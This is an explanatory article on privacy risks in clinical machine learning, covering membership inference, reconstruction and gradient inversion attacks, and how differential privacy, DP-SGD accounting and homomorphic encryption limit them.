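# Differential privacy and homomorphic encryption in health machine learning: what they guarantee, what they cost and whether regulators accept them

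## Where patient data can leak from a clinical model

Differential privacy and homomorphic encryption are ways to compute with personal data while limiting what anyone learns about the people it describes. A randomised computation is differentially private if its output is almost as likely whether or not any one person's data is included. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, and the decrypted result matches that of the same calculation on the original data. Both have attracted interest in medicine because machine-learning models that read scans or predict admissions need sensitive records from thousands of patients. Which technique a hospital needs depends on where its patients' data could leak, and this changes over the life of a model.

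### One X-ray classifier, from collection to use

A network of hospitals might want software to read chest X-rays. The software would be a model, which is a very long formula that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each of several conditions, such as 78% for pneumonia. Its answers depend on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means finding good values for them.

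First the network collects old X-rays and their diagnoses. CheXpert, a public dataset of this kind, holds 224,313 X-rays from 64,539 Stanford Hospital patients, an average of three or four per patient. Radiologists, archive administrators and whoever prepares the dataset can open the images. Staff normally remove names and record numbers before training.

Training runs in small steps. The computer passes a batch of films through the model, measures how wrong the answers are, and works out the gradient, which gives for every parameter how fast the error would change if that parameter moved a little. It then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

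θ ← θ − η · g

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the average gradient over the batch and η for the step size. The computer calculates g directly from the patients' images, so g can carry information about the patients.

If the hospitals pool their films on one machine, its operator (often a cloud company) can see them all. In federated learning, each hospital instead trains on its own films and sends only gradients or updated parameters to a coordinating server, which averages them and sends the result back.

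After training, the network may publish the model's parameters, or it may keep them on a server and let outsiders submit images and see the resulting probabilities, which security researchers call black-box access. When doctors start using the model, they send whoever runs it the X-rays of new patients, whose data was not used in training.

| Stage | What someone could see | Who could see it | What could leak |
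|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Films and diagnoses | Hospital staff, dataset curators | The full record |
| Pooled training | Films and diagnoses | Operator of the computers | The full record |
| Federated training | Gradients or updated parameters | Coordinating server | Possibly a rebuilt training image |
| Release | The model or its answers | Anyone with a copy or a login | Whether a patient was in the training data, sometimes more |
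| Use | A new patient's film and result | Operator of the server | The new patient's film and result |

### Memorisation survives the removal of names

Removing the name from a chest X-ray leaves the ribs, heart and lungs visible, and these differ from person to person. *CheXGenBench* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic chest X-rays, includes a neural network that judges whether two X-rays come from the same patient. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that re-identified patients from the anatomy in their brain scans with 100% accuracy. Someone who has one named image of a patient may therefore be able to identify that patient's unnamed images.

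A trained model can also leak patient data, because it can retain traces of single records. Memorisation is usually defined as how much a model's predictions on a record change when that record is included in the training data. Measuring it takes many models, some trained with the record and some without. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models per dataset, each on the older, de-identified records of a random half of the patients. They then tested the models on each patient's later records, comparing the predictions of the roughly 100 models trained on that patient's history with those of the roughly 100 trained without it.

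The differences were small on average, but for some records the predicted probability moved by more than 70 percentage points. In one large collection of heart traces, the effect was still detectable more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. The harm would fall on patients in ordinary care, with no attacker involved. In the simulations, models trained on a patient's earlier records missed new conditions more often than models trained without them. For example, an X-ray classifier trained on a woman's clear films could be more likely to miss pneumonia when she later develops it. Knolle and colleagues call the number of extra missed diagnoses modest. They deliberately enriched their data for new conditions, so the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a clinic.

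### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a given person's data was used to train a model. For example, an attacker who already has the person's X-ray submits it to the model and notes how confident the answer is. Models tend to be slightly more confident on X-rays from their training set than on comparable new ones. The attacker judges whether the confidence is suspiciously high by comparing it with that of reference models, which are similar models the attacker has trained or downloaded.

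The most detailed measurement on clinical models is by Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. They covered seven datasets of medical images, heart traces and health records, and again trained 200 models per dataset on random halves of the patients, without differential privacy for the main results. For each record they had two sets of confidence values, one from models trained on it and one from models trained without it. With means μ₁ and μ₀ and variances σ₁² and σ₀², the attack's success on that record is

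AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model trained on the record gives it a higher confidence than a model trained without it. A value of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing, and 1 means the two cases never overlap. A patient's score is the highest among that patient's records, since exposing one film exposes the patient's membership.

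On average, the attack did little better than guessing, but in every dataset its AUC was close to 1 for a small group of patients. This group grew with the size of the model. In a set of skin photographs, no patient reached an AUC of 0.95 with the smallest network in the comparison, while about one in ten did with the largest. The share also grew with model size for chest X-rays, but it was smaller. Rare cases were more exposed. Findings suspicious of cancer were almost thirteen times as common among the most vulnerable mammograms as in the whole dataset.

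The near-perfect scores came from attacks using reference models trained on the same hospital's data, which puts an attacker in a very good position. Knolle and colleagues also tried a more realistic attack on two openly available chest X-ray classifiers. They used a single downloaded reference model, needed no graphics processor, and tested 50,000 films, half of them from each classifier's own training source. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. Members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attack may have partly detected differences in the hospitals' image styles rather than whether a particular film was used in training. A real attacker would face the same mixture, but it makes the AUCs poor evidence of what the models retained about any one patient.

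The harm from a successful membership inference attack depends on whose data trained the model. For the X-ray classifier, the attacker learns only that somebody whose film they already have was once imaged in this hospital network, which is not very sensitive. If the network had trained the model only on its lung cancer patients, membership would reveal a diagnosis. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, assessed representative attacks against a list of realistic conditions. They concluded that the attacks are weak threats, and that relying on them to measure privacy risk leads developers to give up accuracy for stronger defences than they need. Their conclusion is fair for the average patient at a general hospital but less reassuring for a patient with a rare finding in a disease-specific dataset.

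### Reconstruction from a finished model

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover the training data itself, such as an image, from a model or its updates. A classifier that returns a few probabilities gives the attacker little information compared with a generator, which returns whole images.

Suppose the hospital network trains an image generator so it can share synthetic X-rays in place of real ones. The generator can still leak patient data by copying its training images. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, using 10,000 chest X-rays and a latent diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images. They generated as many X-rays as the model had trained on, then searched for copies with a second network built to recognise an X-ray even after rotation, flipping or a change of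 contrast. They found copies of 32.6% of the training X-rays, and 54.5% of the synthetic X-rays were copies of a patient's image.

Those numbers depend on what counts as a copy. The researchers set the threshold so that only about 5% of training films had an equally close match among 10,000 real films held back from training, so 5% is the natural baseline for the 32.6%. In a hand check of 100 pairs, the detector caught 83.3% of the copies and correctly identified 94.2% of the novel images. A generative adversarial network, another type of generator, produced X-rays of nearly the same quality with almost no copies, so realistic images are possible without this leakage. The researchers also had the training set to compare against. An outsider with only the synthetic films would not know which were copies, and would need another image of the patient to identify whose film had been copied.

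Leakage appears milder in models of health records, which treat a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, and predict how it continues. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) varied how much the attacker knew. They flagged a patient when a sensitive diagnosis, absent from the prompt, appeared in more than 30% of the generated continuations. Prompts containing only the patient's age produced no flags. Prompts containing the first 50 codes of the record produced 202 flags for mental health conditions. Of these, 72% were correct, but they covered only 11% of the patients who had such a diagnosis.

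A model can correctly guess a sensitive fact about a patient without having memorised that patient's record. For example, one flagged prompt contained a very low count of CD8 immune cells, from which a doctor might also suspect HIV. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by training a model on the records of 228,508 patients, each with a random label, A or B, that medical knowledge could not predict. The model recovered the labels of its training patients with an AUC of 0.549, against 0.500 for patients outside the training set. A model deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients scored 1.000, so the test does detect strong memorisation.

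In a separate test on the model without labels, Stibbe and colleagues gave it just enough of each record to make the record unique, then checked whether the continuation included a depression diagnosis. It did for 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for other patients. On this evidence, a large, sensibly trained record model retains some information about its patients, but the attacks tried so far do not reliably extract any one person's history. However, the models tested were rather small, and an average can hide a few badly exposed patients, as it did in the membership results.

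### Reconstruction from gradients

In federated learning, hospitals keep their images and send only model updates to a server, but those updates can still reveal patient data. In a gradient inversion attack, the server starts with an image of random noise, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the image until its gradient matches the one the hospital sent. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (Jiang, Ma and Yang, 2025) treats this as a central weakness of federated training in health care. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the training protocol but studies what it receives, from a malicious one, which alters the model to make the updates leak more.

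How closely an attacker can rebuild training images from model updates varies a great deal with the method. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) tested five attacks on an undefended model using small everyday photographs. One attack rebuilt the images with a similarity score of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, and the other four scored between 0.38 and 0.50. The paper also found that images could be reconstructed from an undefended chest X-ray model. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to rebuild an image by gradient matching in a modern, performance-optimised set-up, even when the update comes from a single image. A hospital that trusts the server to follow the protocol therefore probably has limited cause for worry about this attack,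 but the finding does not extend to a malicious server.

Federated learning does not protect the finished model from attacks, however the updates are handled, as Knolle and colleagues point out in their membership audit. The averaged model was still trained on every hospital's films, and an outsider can query it in the same way as any other model.

### Which technique covers which leak

Differential privacy is applied during training. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual method for neural networks across 74 studies. The method limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. This limits how much one example can change the finished model, and the attacks on that model depend on such changes. The method does not hide the training X-rays from the company whose machines do the training, or protect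 the X-rays of new patients once the model is in use.

Homomorphic encryption covers that second group of leaks. The hospital encrypts the new patient's film, the server runs the model on the ciphertext (the encrypted film) without being able to read it, and the hospital decrypts the answer. But the decrypted answer is essentially the same as the unprotected model's, so anyone entitled to read it can still use it for membership inference. Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, found the same gap with a different attack, in which the attacker copies a model through its answers. Encryption protected the inputs and parameters, but the outputs needed separate controls. A network that trains on rented servers and then publishes its classifier is exposed to both groups of leaks, so it would need both differential privacy and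 homomorphic encryption. Neither technique prevents the staff who assemble the films from reading them.

Data protection duties depend on whether the finished classifier still counts as personal data, which EU and UK law define as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Most of these duties do not apply to anonymous data, from which nobody can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used. Removing names does not make data anonymous if someone could still identify a person by such means.

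## What differential privacy promises a patient

Suppose the hospital network trains its X-ray classifier twice, once with a woman's films in the training data and once without. Membership inference works when the two classifiers behave differently on her films. Differential privacy limits that difference for her and for every other patient, whatever attack someone later tries.

### The definition

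Training involves random choices, so the same films can produce many slightly different classifiers, some more probable than others. Differential privacy compares those probabilities with and without one person's data. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, set out the original definition, which they first published in 2006. The form most common in practice adds a second number, δ. A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

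Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For any outcome, such as a classifier that gives the woman's film a pneumonia probability above 95%, the chance of that outcome with her data in the training set is at most e^ε times the chance without it, plus δ. The multiplier e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. The same limit holds if the two datasets are swapped, so it also covers outcomes that her data makes less likely. If ε and δ were both zero, the classifier could not depend on any patient's data and would learn nothing.

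Neighbouring datasets differ in one person's data. In the 2017 version of the definition, one dataset contains a person whom the other lacks. In the 2006 version, one person's record is replaced with another's, so the datasets stay the same size. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so a computation with ε = 1 under the add-or-remove rule may have ε = 2 under the replacement rule. Two studies that both report ε = 1 may therefore offer different protection.

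The inequality has to hold for every pair of datasets, including pairs that differ by a patient with a very unusual film. This matters because membership attacks succeed mostly on such patients. Because the inequality must hold for every pair, nobody can confirm the guarantee by inspecting a finished model. The primer *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a school that publishes a harmless-looking "representative" grade average of 3.5. If the school took the grade of the alphabetically first student, it has revealed that student's grade exactly.

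The allowance δ needs to be very small. A program that publishes each patient's complete record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With δ = 1/64,539, it would expose on average one of the 64,539 patients in CheXpert. Dwork and colleagues object to this kind of "lottery" and note that the (ε, δ) version keeps roughly the meaning of the original when δ is much smaller than one divided by the number of people. Mohammadi and colleagues report that medical researchers often set δ at around one divided by the size of the dataset, which is large by that standard. The definition alone would allow whole records to be published at random, although the usual noise methods do not do this.

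### How far an attacker's belief can move

Take δ = 0, and an attacker who puts the chance that the woman's data is in the training set at 10%. That is odds of 1 to 9. After seeing the classifier, the attacker multiplies those odds by how much more probable this classifier is with her data than without it. Differential privacy caps that multiplier at e^ε. For a starting belief p, the new belief can therefore be at most

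p / ( p + (1 − p) · e^(−ε) )

With ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.7 to 9, a belief of about 23%. With ε = 8, they can rise to 2,981 to 9, or about 99.7%. The belief can also fall, but with ε = 1 it can't fall below 3.9%.

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) prove in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* that this limit is equivalent to the definition of differential privacy when δ = 0. They assume an attacker who has everyone's records, including the woman's, but doesn't know whether hers was included in the dataset. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives the same limit for the best possible membership attack.

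So ε limits a change in likelihood, and nobody can use it alone to calculate the probability that someone will identify the patient. The 23% also depends on the attacker's starting estimate of 10%, which comes from outside the model. An attacker who started at 50%, perhaps because the woman lives near the hospital, could reach 73% with the same ε.

Some critics of differential privacy object that patients should care about absolute risk, since a risk that triples from one in a million is still tiny. Kazan and colleagues reply that ε also limits the absolute change. At ε = 1, an attacker's belief about a patient can rise by at most 24.5 percentage points, wherever it starts. At ε = 8, the limit is 96 points, which allows a rise from 1.8% to 98.2%. The reply is sound for small ε, but at ε = 8 the absolute limit offers patients little protection.

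These figures are upper limits, and real attacks may fall far below them. How far depends partly on how many possibilities the attacker has to choose between. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) shows this with a survey technique from 1965. Each respondent flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails flips again and lets the second coin choose yes or no. The true answer comes out 75% of the time, three times as often as the false one, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the question instead has 3,790 possible answers, one for each emoji, a comparable method at the same ε gives a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time, and ε has to reach about 9.3 before the true one comes out 75% of the time. A fairly large ε may therefore still make it hard to reconstruct an X-ray, because there are so many possible X-rays. The same reasoning does not apply to membership, which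 has only two possible answers.

When δ is above zero, the limit on belief can occasionally fail. Kazan and colleagues explain that δ is not the probability of such a failure, although people often describe it that way. In their example, a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee gave a negative answer in a staff survey. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the published results would always leave the manager's belief between 48% and 52%. If δ is instead one in ten million, the belief is guaranteed to stay in that range only with a probability of at least 99%. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) extends such results to the replacement rule and gives a formula for the largest possible failure probability with Gaussian noise.

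### The limit on a membership test

The definition also limits how well any membership test can perform. Let S be the set of all classifiers that would lead the attacker to declare the woman a member. With her data in the training set, the probability of S is the test's true positive rate. Without her data, it is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

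At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can catch at most about 2.7% of members. At ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000%, which excludes nothing because no rate can exceed 100%. This limit restricts the attacker only when the false positive rate is below about 1 in 3,000. Swapping the two datasets gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 that still allows the test to catch 99.97% of members.

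| ε | e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Most members caught with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23.2% | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 16.9% | 69.1% | 95.3% | 20.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

(All figures assume δ = 0.)

The two limits together cap the AUC of any membership test at e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 0.73 for ε = 1 and 0.9997 for ε = 8. In the audit by Knolle and colleagues, membership tests on models without differential privacy reached AUCs close to 1 for a small group of patients. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each patient would rule out AUCs that high, but ε = 8 would not, although the noise might still defeat the attacks that people actually try.

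### Matching the noise to one person's influence

To meet the definition, a hospital adds random noise in proportion to the calculation's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data could change the result. If the hospital publishes how many of its patients have HIV, adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1.

Dwork and colleagues use Laplace noise, whose probability drops by a factor of e^ε for each unit it moves away from zero. Suppose the hospital publishes 120. If the true count is 119, the noise was +1. If it is 118, the noise was +2, which is e^ε times less probable. The published figure is therefore never more than e^ε times as probable under one count as under its neighbour, as the definition requires.

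Training a neural network usually relies on Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve. For a calculation f with many outputs, the sensitivity is the greatest straight-line distance between its results on neighbouring datasets:

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖₂

The Gaussian mechanism adds noise to each output with a standard deviation of at least

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

This formula applies when ε is below 1, and larger values need a more exact calculation. With ε = 0.5 and δ at one in a million, the HIV count would need noise with a standard deviation of 10.6 patients. That is negligible for a count of 5,000 but nearly as large as a count of 12. The noise does not grow with the number of patients, so counts are proportionally more accurate for large hospitals than for small ones, and for common diseases than for rare ones.

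For a single count, Laplace noise would be smaller, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Gaussian noise does better when one person can affect many numbers at once. If a patient can change each of a million numbers by up to 1, Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of the changes, a million, while Gaussian noise must be scaled only to the straight-line distance, a thousand. But with Gaussian noise δ can't be zero, because the ratio between the heights of two neighbouring bell curves grows without limit in the tails, and δ accounts for those rare results.

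A gradient's length has no natural maximum, so one unusual image can produce a very long gradient. DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy, shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length down to that length before adding the noise.

### Using the result, and using the data again

Nobody can weaken the guarantee by doing further calculations on a differentially private result unless they use the patients' data again. This property, called post-processing, lets the hospital network publish its classifier's parameters, compress them, or answer unlimited queries from outsiders without using more of the privacy budget. Unlike a defence tested only against today's attacks, the guarantee also covers future attacks and information that an attacker obtains years later.

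Each further query of the data weakens the privacy guarantee. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe an attacker who asks a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named Mr. X have it. Each exact answer covers a large group, but subtracting one from the other reveals Mr. X's status. If each answer instead has its own noise and its own ε and δ, a rule called composition says that the two answers together satisfy differential privacy with the sum of the εs and the sum of the δs. The rule holds even when the attacker chooses the second question after seeing the first answer.

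Composition also works across institutions. Dwork and colleagues consider two hospitals with overlapping patients, each running an analysis with the same ε. A patient who attended both has a combined guarantee of 2ε, even if neither hospital knows about the other's analysis. Many older methods have no such rule. A table is k-anonymous if each person in it has the same identifying details as at least k − 1 others, and Cyffers points out that applying this method twice to the same data can leave a person uniquely identifiable. However, a patient's total ε is only useful if somebody calculates it, which hospitals that don't communicate will not do.

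Adding the ε values often overstates the total privacy loss. For 1,000 computations with ε = 0.01 each, addition gives a total of 10. A more careful theorem, which Kazan and colleagues restate, gives about 1.8 if a δ of one in a million is acceptable. The theorem gives a lower total because the privacy losses vary at random and rarely all reach their maximum in the same direction. The lower total matters for neural networks because training takes many small steps, each of which uses the patients' data again.

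### One patient, several scans

Differential privacy protects the unit by which two neighbouring datasets differ, which can be a patient or a single image. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *event-level privacy* as the case where the datasets differ in one event, such as a single row. Many medical imaging studies work this way, treating each image as a separate unit.

For a patient with several scans, this gives weaker protection than the reported ε suggests. If she has five scans in the training data, each protected at ε = 1, removing her completely means removing all five. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e, so five can change it by up to e⁵, or about 148, and her guarantee is only ε = 5. An attacker who starts out 10% confident could become 94% confident, instead of the 23% possible at ε = 1. Her δ also increases, by a factor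 of up to 86, because each further removal multiplies the δ accumulated so far by up to e and adds another δ.

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained classifiers on chest X-rays from five datasets, with a privacy budget of ε = 1 per film at the strictest setting. In one of the datasets, CheXpert, patients have three or four films each on average. If all those films went into training, a typical patient's ε would be between 3 and 4, and frequently scanned patients, who are often the sickest, would have even less protection. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee also applies to images and not to patients. It keeps each patient's films on one side of the split between training and test data, which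 makes the accuracy test fair but doesn't strengthen the privacy guarantee.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes image-level protection as appropriate when each person contributes at most one image, and recommends protecting the whole person otherwise. A hospital can protect the whole patient because it already knows which patient each X-ray belongs to. It could keep one X-ray per patient, or limit the combined influence of each patient's X-rays. It could also divide the privacy budget among them, so that ε = 0.2 per X-ray gives a patient with five X-rays a total of ε = 1. All of these options reduce accuracy, by using fewer X-rays or adding more noise.

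Relatives raise a similar problem. If an attacker knows that a family of four either all joined a genetic study or all stayed out, evidence about one is evidence about all, and the limit on the attacker's belief rises from ε to 4ε. Some proofs avoid this by assuming that people's data are independent. Kazan and colleagues warn that this assumption may be unreasonable for a contagious disease.

### Learning about smokers and learning about a participant

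A differentially private study can still show that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes might then raise his premium, even if he never took part. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a leak of his data, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter goal, that a database should reveal nothing about an individual that people could not learn without access to it. Dwork proved in a 2006 paper, also called *Differential Privacy*, that this is impossible in general and that the problem can affect even a person who is not in the database. Differential privacy instead limits the extra risk that a person takes on by participating rather than staying out. EU regulators use a similar with-and-without comparison for AI models.

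Nissim and colleagues use a life insurance example to show which harms differential privacy prevents. Gertrude, who is 65, pays $1,000 a year for life insurance because her insurer thinks she has a 1% chance of dying within the year. A medical study then finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes. Gertrude drinks coffee, so the insurer raises its estimate to 2% and her premium to $2,000, whether or not she took part. If she did take part, and her own tests showed a 50% chance of a fatal stroke, publishing the raw data could push the premium above $50,000. Publishing only a differentially private summary with ε = 0.01 would limit the insurer's estimate to 2.02% and the premium to $2,020. Differential privacy would therefore prevent almost all of the $48,000 increase that her own data would have caused, but not the $1,000 increase that came from other people's data.

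The same holds for clinical models. If a model learns from thousands of other patients that a very low count of CD4 immune cells often accompanies untreated HIV, it can apply that knowledge to anyone whose count is low, however small its ε. Nissim and colleagues defend this result by arguing that nobody can stop other people from joining a study, and that findings about risk often help the people they describe. Their argument is persuasive for smokers, who number many millions, but less so for the few families with a rare inherited disease, who could have prevented the finding by all declining to take part.

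### Where to add the noise

A hospital can add noise to patients' data before analysis, to the training process, or to the results. Adding it to the data requires the least trust. In the 1965 survey, even the interviewer never learns anyone's true answer for certain. In *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems*, Mangala, Rangwala and colleagues (2025) describe this as the local approach, which adds noise to each data point before collection, so patients need not trust an organisation with the originals.

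Adding noise to each patient's data, rather than once to the total, makes the results much less accurate. Suppose 10,000 patients report whether they have HIV. If noise is added to each answer at ε = 1, the estimated total has a standard deviation of about 96 patients. If a trusted hospital counts the true answers and adds noise once, the standard deviation is 1.4. The gap grows with the square root of the number of patients. X-rays lose even more, because the noise would have to make any patient's film hard to tell from any other's, which would leave little of diagnostic value.

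The hospital could also train its classifier normally and then add noise to the finished parameters. It would first need to limit how much one patient's data could change them, and for a deep network the provable limit is usually so large that the noise required would make the model unusable. It could instead add noise to each answer the classifier gives, but then every query would use up some of the privacy budget.

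Mohammadi and colleagues describe a way around that called PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles). The hospital splits its patients into separate groups and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the diagnosis for a set of public, unlabelled films, and the hospital adds noise to the vote counts. Each patient belongs to only one group, so their data can change only one teacher's vote. A "student" model then learns from the public films and the noisy labels. The student can answer any number of queries without further privacy loss, because its answers are post-processing of the noisy labels. The method needs suitable public films and enough patients to train many teachers.

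Adding noise during training avoids both heavy distortion of the data and further privacy loss with each query. Mohammadi and colleagues report that it has given better accuracy and robustness than the alternatives. Unlike the local approach, it requires patients to trust whoever runs the training.

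## Training a clinical model with differential privacy, and the computing it takes

The hospital network has to change the ordinary training step to add noise. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) sets out DP-SGD, the method most developers now use.

### One step of DP-SGD

Suppose the network has 100,000 chest X-rays, one per patient. Each training step then goes as follows.

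1. Draw a batch. Every film enters it independently with the same probability q. With q = 1%, the batch holds about 1,000 films, though the exact number varies.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each film, rather than one average for the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). Gradients shorter than C stay as they are.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
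5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by the expected batch size B and move the parameters:

θ ← θ − (η / B) · ( Σ clipped gᵢ + noise )

Adding or removing one patient changes the sum in step 4 by at most C, so C is the sum's sensitivity. The noise multiplier σ sets the size of the noise relative to C.

The noise has to be added before dividing by the batch size, B. One patient can change the average by only C/B, so noise of size σC added to the average is B times larger than it needs to be. The equations in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues and in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* (Makhanov, Abdikenov and colleagues, 2026) add the noise after averaging. A team that used these equations with a batch of 1,000 would add 1,000 times as much noise as it needed, which would strengthen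 patients' privacy but probably ruin the classifier.

*Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* points out that step 2 also rules out batch normalisation, a common component of image networks. Batch normalisation rescales each film's signals using the other films in the batch, so no film has a gradient of its own to clip. Developers have to replace batch normalisation before training with differential privacy.

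### How large the noise is

With C = 1 and σ = 1, step 5 adds a random number of typical size 1 to the gradient for each of the model's parameters. If the model has a million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about √1,000,000, or 1,000. Dividing by a batch size of 1,000 reduces that length to about 1. The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1, and it reaches 1 only if the gradients from every film point in the same direction. The noise is therefore about as large as the largest possible signal. With a batch of 10,000, the length of the noise falls to about 0.1.

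For a model with d parameters, the noise added to the average gradient has a length of about σC√d / B, where σ is the noise multiplier, C is the clipping limit and B is the batch size. The chest X-ray network that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained has 49.5 million parameters, so with σ = 1 and a batch of 1,000, the noise would be about seven times as long as the largest possible average of the clipped gradients.

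A model can still learn under these conditions because the direction of the noise is random at every step, while the direction of the signal stays roughly the same. Over T steps, the signal adds up in proportion to T and the noise only in proportion to √T.

A larger batch also uses each patient's film more often, which requires a larger σ for the same ε. Abadi and colleagues prove that, for large enough batches, a σ proportional to q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε is sufficient. Dividing by the batch size, qN for N patients, gives the noise in the average gradient:

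noise ∝ √(T ln(1/δ)) / (εN)

Enlarging the batch reduces the noise only up to a point, beyond which the noise no longer depends on batch size. Reducing it further then requires more patients, fewer steps or a larger ε. In this range, doubling the number of patients reduces the noise as much as doubling ε.

### Adding up the privacy loss

A privacy accountant calculates the total ε for the whole training run. Abadi and colleagues give an example that fits the network's 100,000 films. With q = 1%, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001, adding the ε of every step would give well over 100. The best general theorem available in 2016 gave 9.34, and their method, the moments accountant, gave 1.26 for the same training.

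Part of the saving comes from the random batches. A patient's film is in only 1% of them, and an attacker doesn't know which. The rest comes from tracking how the privacy loss varies. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of how much more probable that outcome is with the patient's data than without it. For a range of values λ, the accountant calculates

α(λ) = ln E[ exp(λ · privacy loss) ]

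where E is the average over the random noise. The α values of successive steps simply add up. At the end, the accountant converts the total into a guarantee by finding the λ that makes δ = exp(α(λ) − λε) as small as possible.

Methods for calculating ε have improved since 2016. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares two of them on the same training parameters. Rényi accounting, which is close to the 2016 method, gives an ε of 3.43, while a newer method that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss gives 1.96. Both are valid upper limits, so a hospital using the newer method can add less noise and still guarantee patients the same ε.

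Clinical studies often use the older privacy accounting methods. The table in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, the published version of the review by Mohammadi and colleagues, lists Rényi accounting or the moments accountant for many studies and no accountant for some.

The breast ultrasound study by Makhanov and colleagues gives widely different values of ε. Its abstract puts ε below 1, but its methods section gives about 30,250 by simple addition and about 270 by a rougher version of modern accounting, for σ = 2 and 12,500 steps. Neither calculation includes the privacy gained from choosing batches at random, and a standard accountant that included it would give roughly 13. If the code adds the noise after averaging, as the printed algorithm does, the noise is 32 times larger than σ = 2 implies and ε could be below 1. Makhanov and colleagues call their experiments exploratory,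 but a hospital could not use any of these figures to tell patients how well the model protects them.

### When the code shuffles and the accountant assumes sampling

Many programs replace the random sampling in step 1 with shuffling. They put the films in random order and cut the list into equal batches, so each film appears exactly once per pass through the data. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that people do this for efficiency, while the analysis assumes independent sampling. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still shuffle.

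Chua and colleagues show that for σ = 0.5, 10,000 steps and δ of one in a million, the accountant reports an ε below 1.96 when the true value with shuffling is above 10.99. An attacker's odds can rise about sevenfold at an ε of 1.96 and about 59,000-fold at 10.99. With random sampling, a film might appear in several batches or in none, and this uncertainty protects the patient. Shuffling removes much of that uncertainty, and because the batches have a fixed size, even those without her film can help reveal where it was.

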